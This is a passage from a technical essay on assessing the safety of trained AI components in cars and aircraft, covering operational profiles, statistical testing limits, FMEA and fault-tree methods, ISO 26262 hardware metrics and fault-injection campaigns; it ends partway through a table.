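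This reading does not settle what to enter in the safety assessment. Conventional practice leaves software mistakes out of the fault tree, the diagram that traces an unwanted event to component failures. Treating the sign detector the same way would count its 8% miss rate as zero. Pai instead includes the model's insufficient performance in the tree as a separate entry with its own probability, and acknowledges that this departs from recommended practice. This seems justified, since an error that the requirement permits still reaches the rest of the aircraft.

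The slides also allow a qualified model to have open problem reports, which in conventional software are records of known defects that remain in the product. Such a report can describe the faulty code and the conditions that trigger it. For a trained model, the closest equivalent is a list of conditions under which it performs badly, and nobody can be sure the list is complete.

### The same model on different roads

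Pai's sum requires the probability of every input, and nobody knows how often a car will see each possible picture. Reliability engineers have long had the same problem with ordinary software, and they address it with an operational profile, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as a probability distribution over the inputs that a system receives in operation.

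In practice, engineers work with groups of inputs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes the method for teams of AI agents. An assessor divides the inputs into groups of roughly equal difficulty, estimates the failure probability f_k in each group, and weights it by the group's share of use, p_k:

P(failure) = Σ p_k f_k.

Pai notes that Dong and colleagues also used operational profiles to define reliability measures for neural-network classifiers. The following figures for a lane detector are invented.

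| Condition | Wrong answers | Share of pictures, summer | Share of pictures, winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road in daylight | 0.01% | 80% | 50% |
| Night or rain | 0.1% | 19% | 46% |
| Low sun on a wet road | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| **All pictures** | | **0.077% wrong** | **0.251% wrong** |

The failure probability more than triples between summer and winter, although the model is the same. In a real example, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A weighted average gives 87% for a user whose questions resemble the first test nine times out of ten, and 59% for a user with the opposite mix. The evaluation's own mixes were illustrations and not measurements of real use, but the average score depends on the mix either way.

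A supplier therefore cannot state a failure probability for a model without saying where and how people will use it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the same point about ordinary programs, and added that nobody knew how to convert a reliability measured in one environment into a prediction for another. The weighted sum partly solves this problem, since a car maker can replace the shares for Spain with those for Norway. It works only if the groups capture everything that affects the model, so that wet roads in Norway, for example, are about as difficult for it as wet roads in Spain.

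The shares are often uncertain. When the record of past use is short, *More Agents, More Reliable?* bases its calculation on a set of plausible profiles, so that the result does not depend on a single guess about usage.

Daniels and Tudor consider unfamiliar inputs a fundamental objection to software failure rates. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failure, then fails on the next leap day. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call this a textbook sampling mistake, because tests of a date-dependent program must sample all the dates on which it will run. Ladkin likewise points out that past success gives no confidence about kinds of input the tests never included.

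They are right that the example shows a badly designed test rather than a flaw in statistics. However, the mistake is easier to avoid with dates than with pictures. A programmer can see that the date is an input, whereas the feature that makes the model fail on a road picture might be a strip of fresh tar beside a faded line, and the testers may not have thought to include one. Recording pictures at random from real driving helps because nobody has to anticipate the tar, but it protects only against conditions that occur in the places and months of the recording.

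Inputs also change after the test. Pai proposes describing the operating conditions carefully and stating the failure probability only for a period in which the input distribution should stay stable. If a road authority introduces a new kind of lane marking, that period may end without anyone at the car company noticing.

### What an average hides

In the invented example, low sun on a wet road accounts for 1% of summer pictures but about 65% of the wrong answers. A driver heading into the sunset after rain faces an error rate of 5%, 65 times the average of 0.077%. The errors also cluster, so the steering controller may receive many bad positions in a row. If the errors were spread evenly over the year, the average would be the same, but the controller could handle them much more easily.

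One remedy, proposed in *CUBICS* (2026), is for engineers to argue for a separate bound on the failure probability in each combination of conditions such as rain, wind and time of day, and then compare the bounds with results from operation. *CUBICS* tests this in a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles where the true failure rates are known. In practice, engineers would not know the true rates and would have few results for rare combinations.

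Zero-one loss also ignores the size and direction of an error. With a tolerance of 20 centimetres, a lane position estimate that is 25 centimetres off counts the same as one that is three metres off. For a component that raises an alarm, a missed danger counts the same as a false alarm.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how recording the type of each error affects an assessor's confidence in a system. Their example is an automated car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes. Recording error types made no difference as long as the monitor made no errors. They then supposed that it failed once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who distinguished misses from false alarms needed about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95%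 confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who did not. Under weaker assumptions about the monitor, no number of further correct decisions was enough, because a single miss was strong evidence against the hope that misses practically never happen.

These are worst-case calculations with illustrative targets, and Salako and Muhammad do not connect them to accident rates, so the factor of a thousand should not be applied to a real car. Still, a component that can fail in several ways needs a failure probability for each, and each probability needs its own evidence.

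### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a model has failure probability p and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, testers need enough passes that a model as bad as p would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving them:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

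The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The same reasoning applied to the survival formula e^(−λt) gives 3/λ hours for a failure rate λ. IEC 61508 contains a table with the same numbers.

| Claim | Evidence needed at 95% confidence, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands |
| Below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per demand | 15,000 demands |
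| Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours |
| Below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours |

A demand is an occasion on which the component has to act. (The 95% is easy to misread. It means that a model no better than the limit would fail the test campaign at least 95% of the time, which is different from a 95% chance that this particular model is good enough.)

The second row is the target in Pai's example, where the component must recognise a "no entry" sign as the aircraft taxis towards it. Pai assumes about two such signs per flight, so 15,000 encounters would take 7,500 flights, which is a large but possible test programme. Testing to the target in the last row is not possible, because a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years.

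The calculation also assumes that the model passes every test, which is difficult for a trained model. With one failure, the standard calculation requires about 4.7/p trials, or nearly 24,000 for Pai's target. Developers will be tempted to retrain the model on the case it failed. Daniels and Tudor point out that any change to the software restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results. Keeping them is harder to justify for a retrained model than for a program with one corrected line, because retraining may also have changed the model's other answers.

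Butler and Finelli considered whether developers could avoid the long test by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. They used data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed bugs. The target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input at ten inputs per second. If the improvement continued at the same pace, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

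Faster computers solve only part of the testing problem. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that very large simulated tests had become feasible, but that the doubt was now about the simulator and the method of deciding whether each answer was right. The same applies to trained models. A modern chip can process 15,000 pictures in minutes, but somebody still has to obtain 15,000 independent, representative situations and establish the correct answer for each.

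### When the tests resemble each other

A camera that takes 25 pictures a second produces 15,000 in ten minutes. If all of them show the same dry motorway, the lane detector can pass every test and still fail in rain. When successive pictures are similar, the long-run share of wrong answers is still well defined, but the 3/p rule no longer applies.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated how much dependence between tests matters. Their model has two parameters, the failure probability x and the probability r that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. The tests are independent if r equals x. If r is 1, every test repeats the result of the first, so the chance of passing all of them is 1 − x, however many are run. A system with a failure probability slightly above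 10⁻⁴ would then pass a million tests with a probability of almost 0.9999.

Real tests lie between these extremes, and an assessor seldom knows where. Salako and Zhao therefore worked out the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's initial beliefs. In one case, the assessor gave a 5% chance to positive correlation, in which successes and failures tend to cluster. As the system passed more tests, this lowest confidence rose, then eventually fell towards zero. A system that fails on average once in 20,000 tests meets a target of 10⁻⁴, but it should fail about 50 times in a million. If it has not failed at all, the likelier explanation may be that the tests were too similar or that the testers could not recognise a failure.

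Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which doubts about independence matter much less if the assessor thinks the software may be perfect, since perfect software would also pass every test. An assessor usually cannot make that assumption about a trained model.

The practical remedy is to count situations rather than images. Pai's component examines 12 images at each encounter with a sign, so 15,000 encounters produce 180,000 images but at most 15,000 independent trials, and fewer if many encounters involve the same sign in the same weather. Pai accepts that successive images are not independent. The method assumes independence only to set requirements, and Pai states that engineers must verify the component with realistic, correlated data.

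### Claims that testing cannot support

Bayesian statistics allows an assessor to combine test results with earlier evidence, which might seem to offer a way around the billions of hours. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculated how far it goes. For an assessor who starts with no useful knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours with probability

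t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 hours without failure, so an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of testing. An assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must essentially have believed before the test that the system would last that long.

Such a belief needs its own evidence, and a good record on earlier projects provides only limited support. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five successes. The formula assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a new kind of trained model.

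Daniels and Tudor see limits like these as a reason to rely on development standards, and cite nearly 30 years of good service from aircraft software. In their 2022 reply, Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is impressive, but object that arguing from it is itself statistical, and that a good record after years of flying is different from confidence before the first flight. The objection is stronger for trained models, which have no such record in aviation.

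They also point out that many safety targets are modest enough to test. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency had to fail no more than once in a thousand demands, and its assessors eventually demonstrated this with high confidence by statistical testing. The target could be this modest because the plant had other protection, including a separate hard-wired system. Pai's sign detector also has a backup, since the pilots look for the signs too. If a trained model were the only protection against a catastrophic accident, its target would be near 10⁻⁹ per hour, and no feasible test could show that the model met it.

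## Failure-mode tables and fault trees for AI components

Engineers list the distinct ways an AI component can fail, as well as measuring its error rate, because different failures can need different defences even when they are equally common. For example, a lane detector might miss a line or put it in the wrong place, and an error rate alone doesn't show which mistake will reach the steering controller. Engineers list these failures using two methods that are much older than today's trained models. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) uses a table to trace each component's failures up to their effects, while a fault tree traces an unwanted event down to its causes.

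### How an FMEA works

In their 2018 lane-centering study, Becker and colleagues describe seven steps, taken from a car-industry guideline:

1. List each function of the component, such as "locate the left lane line".
2. Identify the ways in which each function can fail.
3. Describe the effects of each failure and grade their severity.
4. Identify the possible causes.
5. Estimate how likely each cause is.
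6. Identify the measures that already prevent or detect the failure.
7. Estimate how likely those measures are to detect it.

Becker and colleagues stopped after the fourth step because a generic concept lacks the design data that the remaining steps need. They still found 53 failure modes and 211 potential faults, and they expected engineers to update the table throughout development.

Guide words help with the second step. In a companion analysis of the same design, the study applied seven of them (loss, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked) to 24 functions and identified 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a vehicle-level hazard. These 113 included all seven malfunctions for "detect left roadway markings" but none of the six for storing data.

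The following rows are an illustrative FMEA for the AI component in a lane keeper.

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Local effect | Effect on the car | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed lane line | Worn paint; too few such roads in the training data | No position for that line | Too little steering, so the car drifts out of a bend | Line absent from several pictures in a row | Follow the other line briefly, then warn the driver |
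| False line | Tar seam or old roadworks marking | Position for a line that does not exist | Car steers towards the next lane | Lane width changes abruptly | Reject implausible widths; limit steering force |
| Shifted line | Knocked camera; corrupted sum in the chip | Real line, wrong position | Car drives too close to the line or across it | Comparison with a second sensor | Check camera alignment; slow down if sensors disagree |
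| Late output | Chip overloaded, or slowed by heat | Correct position for an earlier moment | Corrections come late and the car weaves | Time stamp and timer | Discard old results; warn the driver |
| Frozen output | Stalled software; control fault in the chip | Same position repeated | Car holds its course while the road bends | Counter that must change with every picture | Restart the component; warn the driver |
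| Overconfident output | Scene unlike the training data | Wrong position with a high confidence score | Controller trusts the wrong position over better information | Separate monitor for unfamiliar scenes | Never let the score alone override other checks |

Each row matters according to its effect on the car. Becker and colleagues rated too little steering as ASIL B if an attentive driver supervises the car, but too much steering as ASIL D in every car they considered, assuming no limit on steering force. In a car with an attentive driver, detecting a line that isn't there therefore needs stricter treatment than missing a real one.

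The rows also differ in how easy the failure is to detect. A timer catches a late output and a counter catches a frozen one, without any information about the road. A shifted line is harder to detect. If a knocked camera shifts both lines by half a metre, the lane width still looks right, so only another source of information can reveal the mistake. An overconfident output is even harder to detect, because the confidence score that should warn the controller is itself wrong.

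Analysts often combine steps three, five and seven into a single score. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) does this for medical AI by multiplying scores for occurrence, severity and lack of detectability:

risk priority number = O × S × D.

Its occurrence scale runs from failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases to failures in more than 5%. In the first round, analysts ignore existing quality checks so that these do not bias the scores.

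The product S × O × D is convenient for sorting a long table, but it can rank a nuisance above a fatal failure. On scales of 1 to 10, a fatal failure with S = 10, O = 2 and D = 3 has a product of 60, while a nuisance with S = 3, O = 6 and D = 4 has a product of 72. The S, O and D ratings are also expert opinions, which can become outdated. The medical paper describes hardware failures as fairly rare, with a minimal chance of passing undetected. The ByteDance studies have since found GPUs that calculated wrongly while every routine monitor looked normal, so an analyst should not copy that paper's detectability rating.

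### Putting numbers on the hardware

Random hardware faults have rates, so engineers can replace the scores with measured or estimated quantities. The extended table is called an FMEDA, in which the D stands for "diagnostic". According to *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering tools for safety arguments, it records each part's failure rate, how that rate divides among failure modes, and the safety mechanisms that protect against them. For each block of a chip, the calculation is

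λ_residual = λ × d × (1 − c).

Here λ is the block's fault rate, and d is the share of faults that would be dangerous if nothing caught them. The diagnostic coverage c is the share of those dangerous faults that a safety mechanism catches. The residual rate is the rate of dangerous faults that the mechanism does not catch.

The following figures for an AI chip are illustrative, and they assume that every fault is dangerous (d = 1).

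| Block | Fault rate | Coverage | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 100 FIT | 99% | 1 FIT |
| Multiply-accumulate array | 60 FIT | 90% | 6 FIT |
| Control logic | 40 FIT | 97.5% | 1 FIT |
| Whole chip | 200 FIT | | 8 FIT |

ISO 26262 uses three measures to judge such a result. The single-point fault metric is the share of the total fault rate that cannot violate a safety goal on its own:

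SPFM = 1 − (λ_single-point + λ_residual) / λ_total.

Single-point faults are dangerous faults in parts that have no safety mechanism, while residual faults are dangerous faults that are not covered by a part's safety mechanism. The example chip has residual faults but no single-point faults, so its SPFM is 1 − 8/200, or 96%.

The latent fault metric covers faults that do nothing until another fault occurs. Suppose the circuit that checks the memory for flipped bits breaks and always reports "no error". The car drives normally, but the next flipped bit goes uncorrected. Microchip defines a fault as latent if neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices it within a set interval. The metric is

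LFM = 1 − λ_latent / (λ_total − λ_single-point − λ_residual).

The LFM denominator for the example chip is 192 FIT, so an LFM of 90% would allow about 19 FIT of latent faults. A self-test each time the car starts is a common way to find these faults.

The third measure is the absolute rate at which random hardware faults may violate the safety goal. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the limits for this rate. *SG- Safety Goal*, a set of engineers' notes, gives the thresholds for the single-point fault metric, and another set, *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, gives those for the latent fault metric.

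| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric, at least | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Latent fault metric, at least | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Rate of safety-goal violations, at most | 100 FIT | 100 FIT | 10 FIT |

With an SPFM of 96%, the example chip qualifies for ASIL B but falls one percentage point short of ASIL C. The array should be improved first, because it causes 6 of the 8 residual FIT although it has less than a third of the faults. ASIL C allows a residual rate of 3% of 200 FIT, or 6 FIT. Memory and control logic account for 2 of these, which leaves 4 for the array. Its coverage must therefore rise from 90% to 1 − 4/60, or 93.3%.

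ASIL D allows only 2 FIT, and the memory and control logic already use all of it, so even a perfect array would only just reach the threshold. Raising both the array and the control logic to 99% is more realistic and brings the whole chip to 99%.

The ASIL D rate limit of 10 FIT applies to all the hardware that can violate the safety goal, including the camera, the steering controller and the power supply as well as the chip. If all of these could cause the same violation, the chip's 8 FIT would leave only 2 FIT for the rest. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* gives the example of a ready-made control unit rated at 3 FIT, which would leave 7 FIT for the other hardware.

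The standard limits both the ratio and the absolute rate because a chip can do well on one and badly on the other. If the designer doubles the example chip's memory at the same 99% coverage, the residual rate rises from 8 to 9 FIT. But the total rises to 300 FIT, so the SPFM improves to 97% and the chip reaches the ASIL C threshold despite its higher residual rate. Texas Instruments' *Summary of ISO 26262 Safety Metrics at Device Level* (2021) gives the reverse case, a real chip that connects car electronics to the vehicle's data network. Its residual rate is only 3.67 FIT, but its total is 19.08 FIT, so its SPFM is 80.75%, below the threshold for ASIL B. A car maker can still use such a chip if other parts of the system catch its faults.

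The result also depends heavily on d. If the network masks half of the array's dangerous faults, the array's residual rate falls to 3 FIT and the chip's SPFM rises to 97.5%, which meets ASIL C without any change to the hardware. Neural networks do mask many errors, but Jonckers and colleagues found in their experiments that masking varied about twelvefold with the network and its task. A masking figure measured with one lane detector may therefore be wrong after the next software update, which would make the chip's SPFM wrong too.

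Coverage figures are uncertain too. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* lists recognised industry data, statistics from tests or returned parts, and expert judgement as sources. *ISO 26262 fault analysis in safety mechanisms*, a conference presentation on chip verification, recommends dividing the chip into parts, starting with cautious estimates, and refining them only where necessary. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) translates the ASIL D limit into between 1 and 2.3 silent corruptions per 10¹⁶ inferences, depending on the size of the accelerator. Engineers cannot check rates this low by simply running the chip, so they have to cause faults deliberately in a simulation and combine the results with known fault rates.

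### Fault trees

In an FMEA, the analyst considers one failure at a time and so can miss an accident that requires two. Fault trees cover combinations of failures. As In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* explains, the analyst starts with a top event, typically the violation of a safety goal, and works down through AND and OR gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if any event below it occurs, whereas an AND gate requires all of them.

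Take a lane keeper with a plausibility check between the AI component and the steering controller. A small tree for it might look like this:

- Top event: the steering motor receives a dangerously wrong command (OR)
  - K: the steering controller itself fails
  - A wrong lane position gets through (AND)
    - The AI component outputs a wrong position (OR)
      - H: a hardware fault corrupts the position
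      - M: the trained model misplaces the line
    - P: the plausibility check misses it

A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one of them would prevent it. To find the minimal cut sets, write OR as addition and AND as multiplication:

T = K + (H + M)P = K + HP + MP.

The minimal cut sets are {K}, {H, P} and {M, P}. Because {K} has only one member, the steering controller can cause the top event on its own, so an engineer would look there first for a missing safeguard.

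Sharing a part can create a single point of failure that the drawing does not make obvious. Suppose a dip in the supply voltage, W, can corrupt the lane position and disable the plausibility check. W then appears in two branches, and the lower part of the tree becomes (H + M + W)(P + W). Multiplying out gives several terms that contain W, but W alone is enough, so they all reduce to it:

(H + M + W)(P + W) = W + HP + MP.

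The two safeguards now share a cut set with one member, {W}.

If the events are independent and rare, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate and approximately add at an OR gate. Suppose that, in an hour of driving, K has a probability of 10⁻⁸, H of 10⁻⁶ and M of 10⁻², and that the check misses one wrong position in a thousand. Leaving out the voltage dip, the three cut sets contribute

10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁵.

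The trained model and the check together account for about 99.9% of the total. A more reliable chip would barely reduce the risk, while halving the share of wrong positions that the check misses would nearly halve it. These numbers are invented, but a chip that meets a limit of a few FIT is often far less likely to fail than the model it runs.

Pai's tree for the aircraft sign detector has separate events for the model's missed signs and its false alarms. The method is accurate only if its assumption of independence holds. If the plausibility check uses the same camera picture as the model, fog might cause both to fail. If the check missed half of the wrong positions instead of one in a thousand, the contribution of {M, P} would be 500 times larger.

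### What changes for a trained model

Electronics engineers can consult established lists of failure modes. A resistor, for example, can break the circuit, short it, or drift from its rated value. No such list exists for the weights of a trained model, because a single weight has no recognisable function that it could fail to perform. Analysts therefore define the modes by the model's outputs, as in the lane-keeping table. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, uses two modes for models that estimate a number. Either the model gives no answer, or it gives one unacceptably far from the truth. A frozen output is a case of the second, but the thesis recommends examining it separately in some cases because its causes and means of detection differ.

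Defining modes this way also helps when a model deteriorates slowly. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* draws on older work that classifies failures as partial or complete and as sudden or gradual. A lane detector whose accuracy declines as road markings wear away would have a partial, gradual failure. No single image would reveal the decline, so a useful FMEA row would need to specify how the company will monitor accuracy over months.

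The causes also differ. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) tested a pedestrian detector in 50% fog, a level it considered plausible in use. The detector consistently missed children and sometimes detected adults late. Its confidence also fell, and it took longer to process each image. The paper traced the problem to a mismatch between the training data and foggy conditions, and to visibility assumptions that were too loosely specified. Fog therefore caused at least two failure modes at once, missed detections and late outputs, although analysts usually consider each row of a failure table separately.

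A cause of this kind has no FIT rate, and the remedy is new data or a narrower specification. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) therefore uses an FMEA-like table to connect each class of a pedestrian detector's errors to weaknesses in the model, their causes, and measures during design or operation. ISO's specification for AI in road vehicles includes a safety analysis of the dataset itself.

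Severity is the hardest problem because it depends on the scene. Missing a lane line for a second is harmless on a straight, empty road but may be fatal in a bend beside a lorry. Hardware analysts face this too, and grade severity by the worst plausible situation. But a trained model may well miss lane lines more often in bends, whereas a particle strike is no more likely there than on a straight road.

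An FMEA that estimates occurrence and severity separately can badly underestimate risk when errors are more common in the scenes where they are most dangerous. Suppose a lane detector misses the line in 0.1% of images overall, and a miss is dangerous only in sharp bends, which make up 5% of images. Multiplying the two gives dangerous misses in 0.005% of images. But if the detector misses the line in 1% of images of sharp bends and about 0.05% of other images, the overall rate is still about 0.1%, while dangerous misses occur in 0.05% of images, ten times the estimate. The table needs separate rows for scenes where severity and error rate rise together.

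Salay, Angus and Czarnecki made an early attempt to deal with this in *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving*, cited in the survey *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (2021). Their method, classification FMEA, treats confusions between classes as failure modes and assesses the risk of each by the driving decision that follows. For example, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may barely affect braking, but mistaking a pedestrian for part of the road could be fatal. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues later worked with the car supplier DENSO on a safety case for perception components, described in *The missing link* (2021).

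### From failure modes to performance metrics

Developers of trained models work with metrics, such as the share of correct answers, rather than failure modes, so someone has to translate between the two. Under European aviation guidance, applicants should specify how they are linked. In *AI Safety*, a helicopter-conference paper, Ranieri, Lecis and Castaldi (2025) connect the metrics of a two-class model directly to its failure modes, so that a safety requirement can be converted into a performance requirement.

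A failure-mode table for a sign detector starts with missed signs and false alarms, in which the model reports a sign that is not there. The miss rate is the share of real signs that the model misses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sign-free pictures in which it reports a sign. Accuracy combines both errors, so it is a poor measure of safety when signs are rare. If 10 of 1,000 pictures contain a sign, a model that always answers "no sign" is 99% accurate but misses every sign.

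Models that output a number need a different metric. Dalla Corte's thesis uses the exceedance rate, the share of test samples whose error exceeds a safety threshold. This is the measured share of wrong answers under the previous section's zero-one loss, with the tolerance chosen to match a real failure. Dalla Corte proposes the following limits, which depend on the worst effect of a misleading output.

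| Worst effect | Limit over all test data | Limit in difficult conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% less a margin | 15% |
| Major | 5% less a margin | 7.5% |
| Hazardous | 3% less a margin | 4.5% |
| Catastrophic | 1% less a margin | 1.5% |

The margin allows for the model performing worse in use than in the test, and the thesis requires 99.99% confidence in it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one percentage point at that confidence needs about 50,000 independent test samples. A model whose worst failure effect is major could then exceed its threshold in no more than 4% of those samples. European guidance does not currently allow AI for functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, so the last two rows would apply only under future rules.

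Separate limits for difficult conditions are an improvement on a single average. If a model misses one of these limits, the developer must either improve the model or exclude those conditions from its permitted use. But the thesis applies no margin to these limits, even though data for difficult conditions are likely to be scarcest. For example, 3 exceedances in 40 samples meet the 7.5% limit, but the true rate could be as high as about 18% at 95% confidence.

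A larger weakness is that the limits are based on what models can achieve, not on a calculation of risk. Dalla Corte describes them as ambitious but reachable given the state of the art. A minor effect has a cap of 10⁻³ per flight hour, and a model that is wrong in nearly 10% of its outputs could exceed that within seconds. Dalla Corte acknowledges that the limits are not safety objectives on their own, and relies on monitoring, fallback functions and human oversight for the rest. Converting the limits to failures per flight hour is left to future work.

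BSI's traffic-sign example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), does start from the vehicle. The analysis identifies three ways in which stop-sign detection can fail, and each leads to a requirement:

| Failure | Possible consequence | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missed sign | Car does not stop in time | Detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
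| False sign | Car stops unexpectedly and is hit from behind | Avoid a false detection in more than 99% of frames |
| Misplaced sign | Car obeys a sign meant for another road | Locate the sign within 1.2 metres |

The first figure is calculated from the allowed number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, the number of signs the car is expected to encounter, its braking distance, and the number of frames it needs before it can decide. A later stage combines the frames, and much of the system's safety depends on it. At 25 frames per second, a 1% false-detection rate would produce a false stop sign every four seconds on average.

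Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with one training target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score combines missed objects, false detections and the placement of the boxes around objects. A single target is convenient, but a detector can meet it and still violate a safety requirement. For example, a detector that never reports a false sign and places every box perfectly, but misses 8% of signs, scores 0.92, although the first requirement allows it to miss only 5%. Hawkins requires developers to justify that the target satisfies all three requirements, but testing each requirement separately would be simpler.

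The example is strongest where it traces the requirements to the data. The detector must work in specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, sign damage and obstruction, and the training data must cover every viable combination. The developers have about 52,000 German photographs for a car that will drive in Britain. They remove signs that Britain does not use, find too few pictures with heavy rain, and add synthetic ones. In a final check, the selected model scores above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches half its maximum strength. A reviewer can follow the reasoning from a missed stop sign to a shortage of rainy photographs, although synthetic rain may not affect the model as real rain does.

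### Can the table be complete?

The standard objection to an FMEA is that it contains only what the analysts thought of. Becker and colleagues state that the method relies on brainstorming and that their list of 153 malfunctions is not exhaustive. Trained models make this problem worse because the causes of failure include anything that might appear in front of a camera. Guide words help by prompting analysts to consider each deviation of each function, but analysts can still miss specific causes, such as strips of fresh tar. The same limit applies when a language model drafts the rows.

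Some failures also have no obvious row in the table. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. Each part appears to have worked, so a table that lists each part's failures might not include the accident. Pan and colleagues therefore extend FMEA to four levels: technical components, the loop in which the system acts, the system's conduct, and the network of systems and people around it. The lane keeper could have a similar problem if the detector measured positions from the camera but the controller assumed they were measured from the centre of the car.

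One good answer to the objection is that a control may work without identifying the cause of a failure. A lane detector's output can be absent, spurious, wrong, late or stuck, and this short list is much closer to complete than any list of causes. A timer detects a late output whether heat, a software mistake or fog slowed the chip. The argument is weaker for shifted lines and overconfident outputs, because detecting them requires another source of information about the road, and that source may fail under the same unforeseen condition.

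Analysts can also work backwards from past failures. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* recommends combining an FMEA with an investigation of specific failures found in testing. *From Failure to Alignment* groups missed detections into classes of obstacle, so that a single missed detection in fog can lead to changes in the data, the model or the requirements. Pan and colleagues recommend continuing this analysis once the system is in service, but warn that incident reports rarely record how much people used the system. The reports can therefore add failure modes to the table but can't show how often each one occurs.

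Using several methods also helps. A guide to risk analysis from the German car industry association VDA (2025) covers FMEA alongside event trees, common cause analysis and other methods. In the lane-centering study, an analysis that started from control actions found a hazard that the analysts had not listed separately when using guide words, in which neither the driver nor the car is steering. They classified it under an existing hazard, improper handover of control.

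Statistical testing on randomly recorded pictures can expose failures that the analysts did not imagine. If an error fits no row, the table is incomplete. This check is weakest for rare causes with severe effects, and the table remains the main defence against those.

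## Measuring vulnerability by injecting faults

For a new AI chip, engineers can measure d, the share of dangerous faults, and c, the diagnostic coverage, with a fault-injection campaign. This is a series of experiments in which they deliberately cause faults and count the consequences.

### The steps of a campaign

1. Choose a fault model, which is the kind of disturbance to imitate. For a soft error, engineers flip one bit once. For a permanent defect, they hold a signal at 0 or 1, which they call a stuck-at fault.
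2. Choose the injection sites, such as weights, registers or wires, and for soft errors the moment of the flip.
3. Choose the workload: a trained model and a set of inputs.
4. Run the workload without faults and save the outputs. This is the golden run.
5. Inject a fault, run the same workload again, and compare the outputs with the golden run.
6. Remove the fault, reset everything, and go on to the next one.

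Injecting one fault per run is realistic for soft errors. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) estimates 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ upsets per day for each flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit) in geostationary orbit. At that rate, a hypothetical accelerator with 10,000 flip-flops would have about one upset a year, and the chance of two independent upsets in the same 10-millisecond inference would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. The estimate leaves out single particles that flip several neighbouring bits at once.

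Each run then falls into one of four classes.

| Outcome | Image classifier | Lane detector |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | Same scores as in the golden run | Same position |
| Tolerable deviation | Scores change, chosen class does not | Position moves by less than the tolerance |
| Critical corruption | Chosen class changes | Position moves by more than the tolerance |
| Crash or hang | No answer | No new position |

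Engineers compare the output of each run with an injected fault to that of the golden run, which has no injected fault. A fault counts as masked if it leaves the output unchanged, even if that output is wrong. For a lane detector, engineers can decide how much deviation to tolerate by feeding corrupted lane positions into a simulation of the whole car.

Resetting the chip after every run hides how long an error lasts. Memon and colleagues count the 39 consecutive wrong answers in their proton test as one event, because they came from one corrupted state. A simulated campaign that resets the chip before each picture would also record one event, but not its duration.

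### Four places to inject

| Level | What must already exist | What engineers can observe | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software of the trained model | The trained model | How a wrong weight or intermediate value affects the answer | Most effects of the circuit, including hangs |
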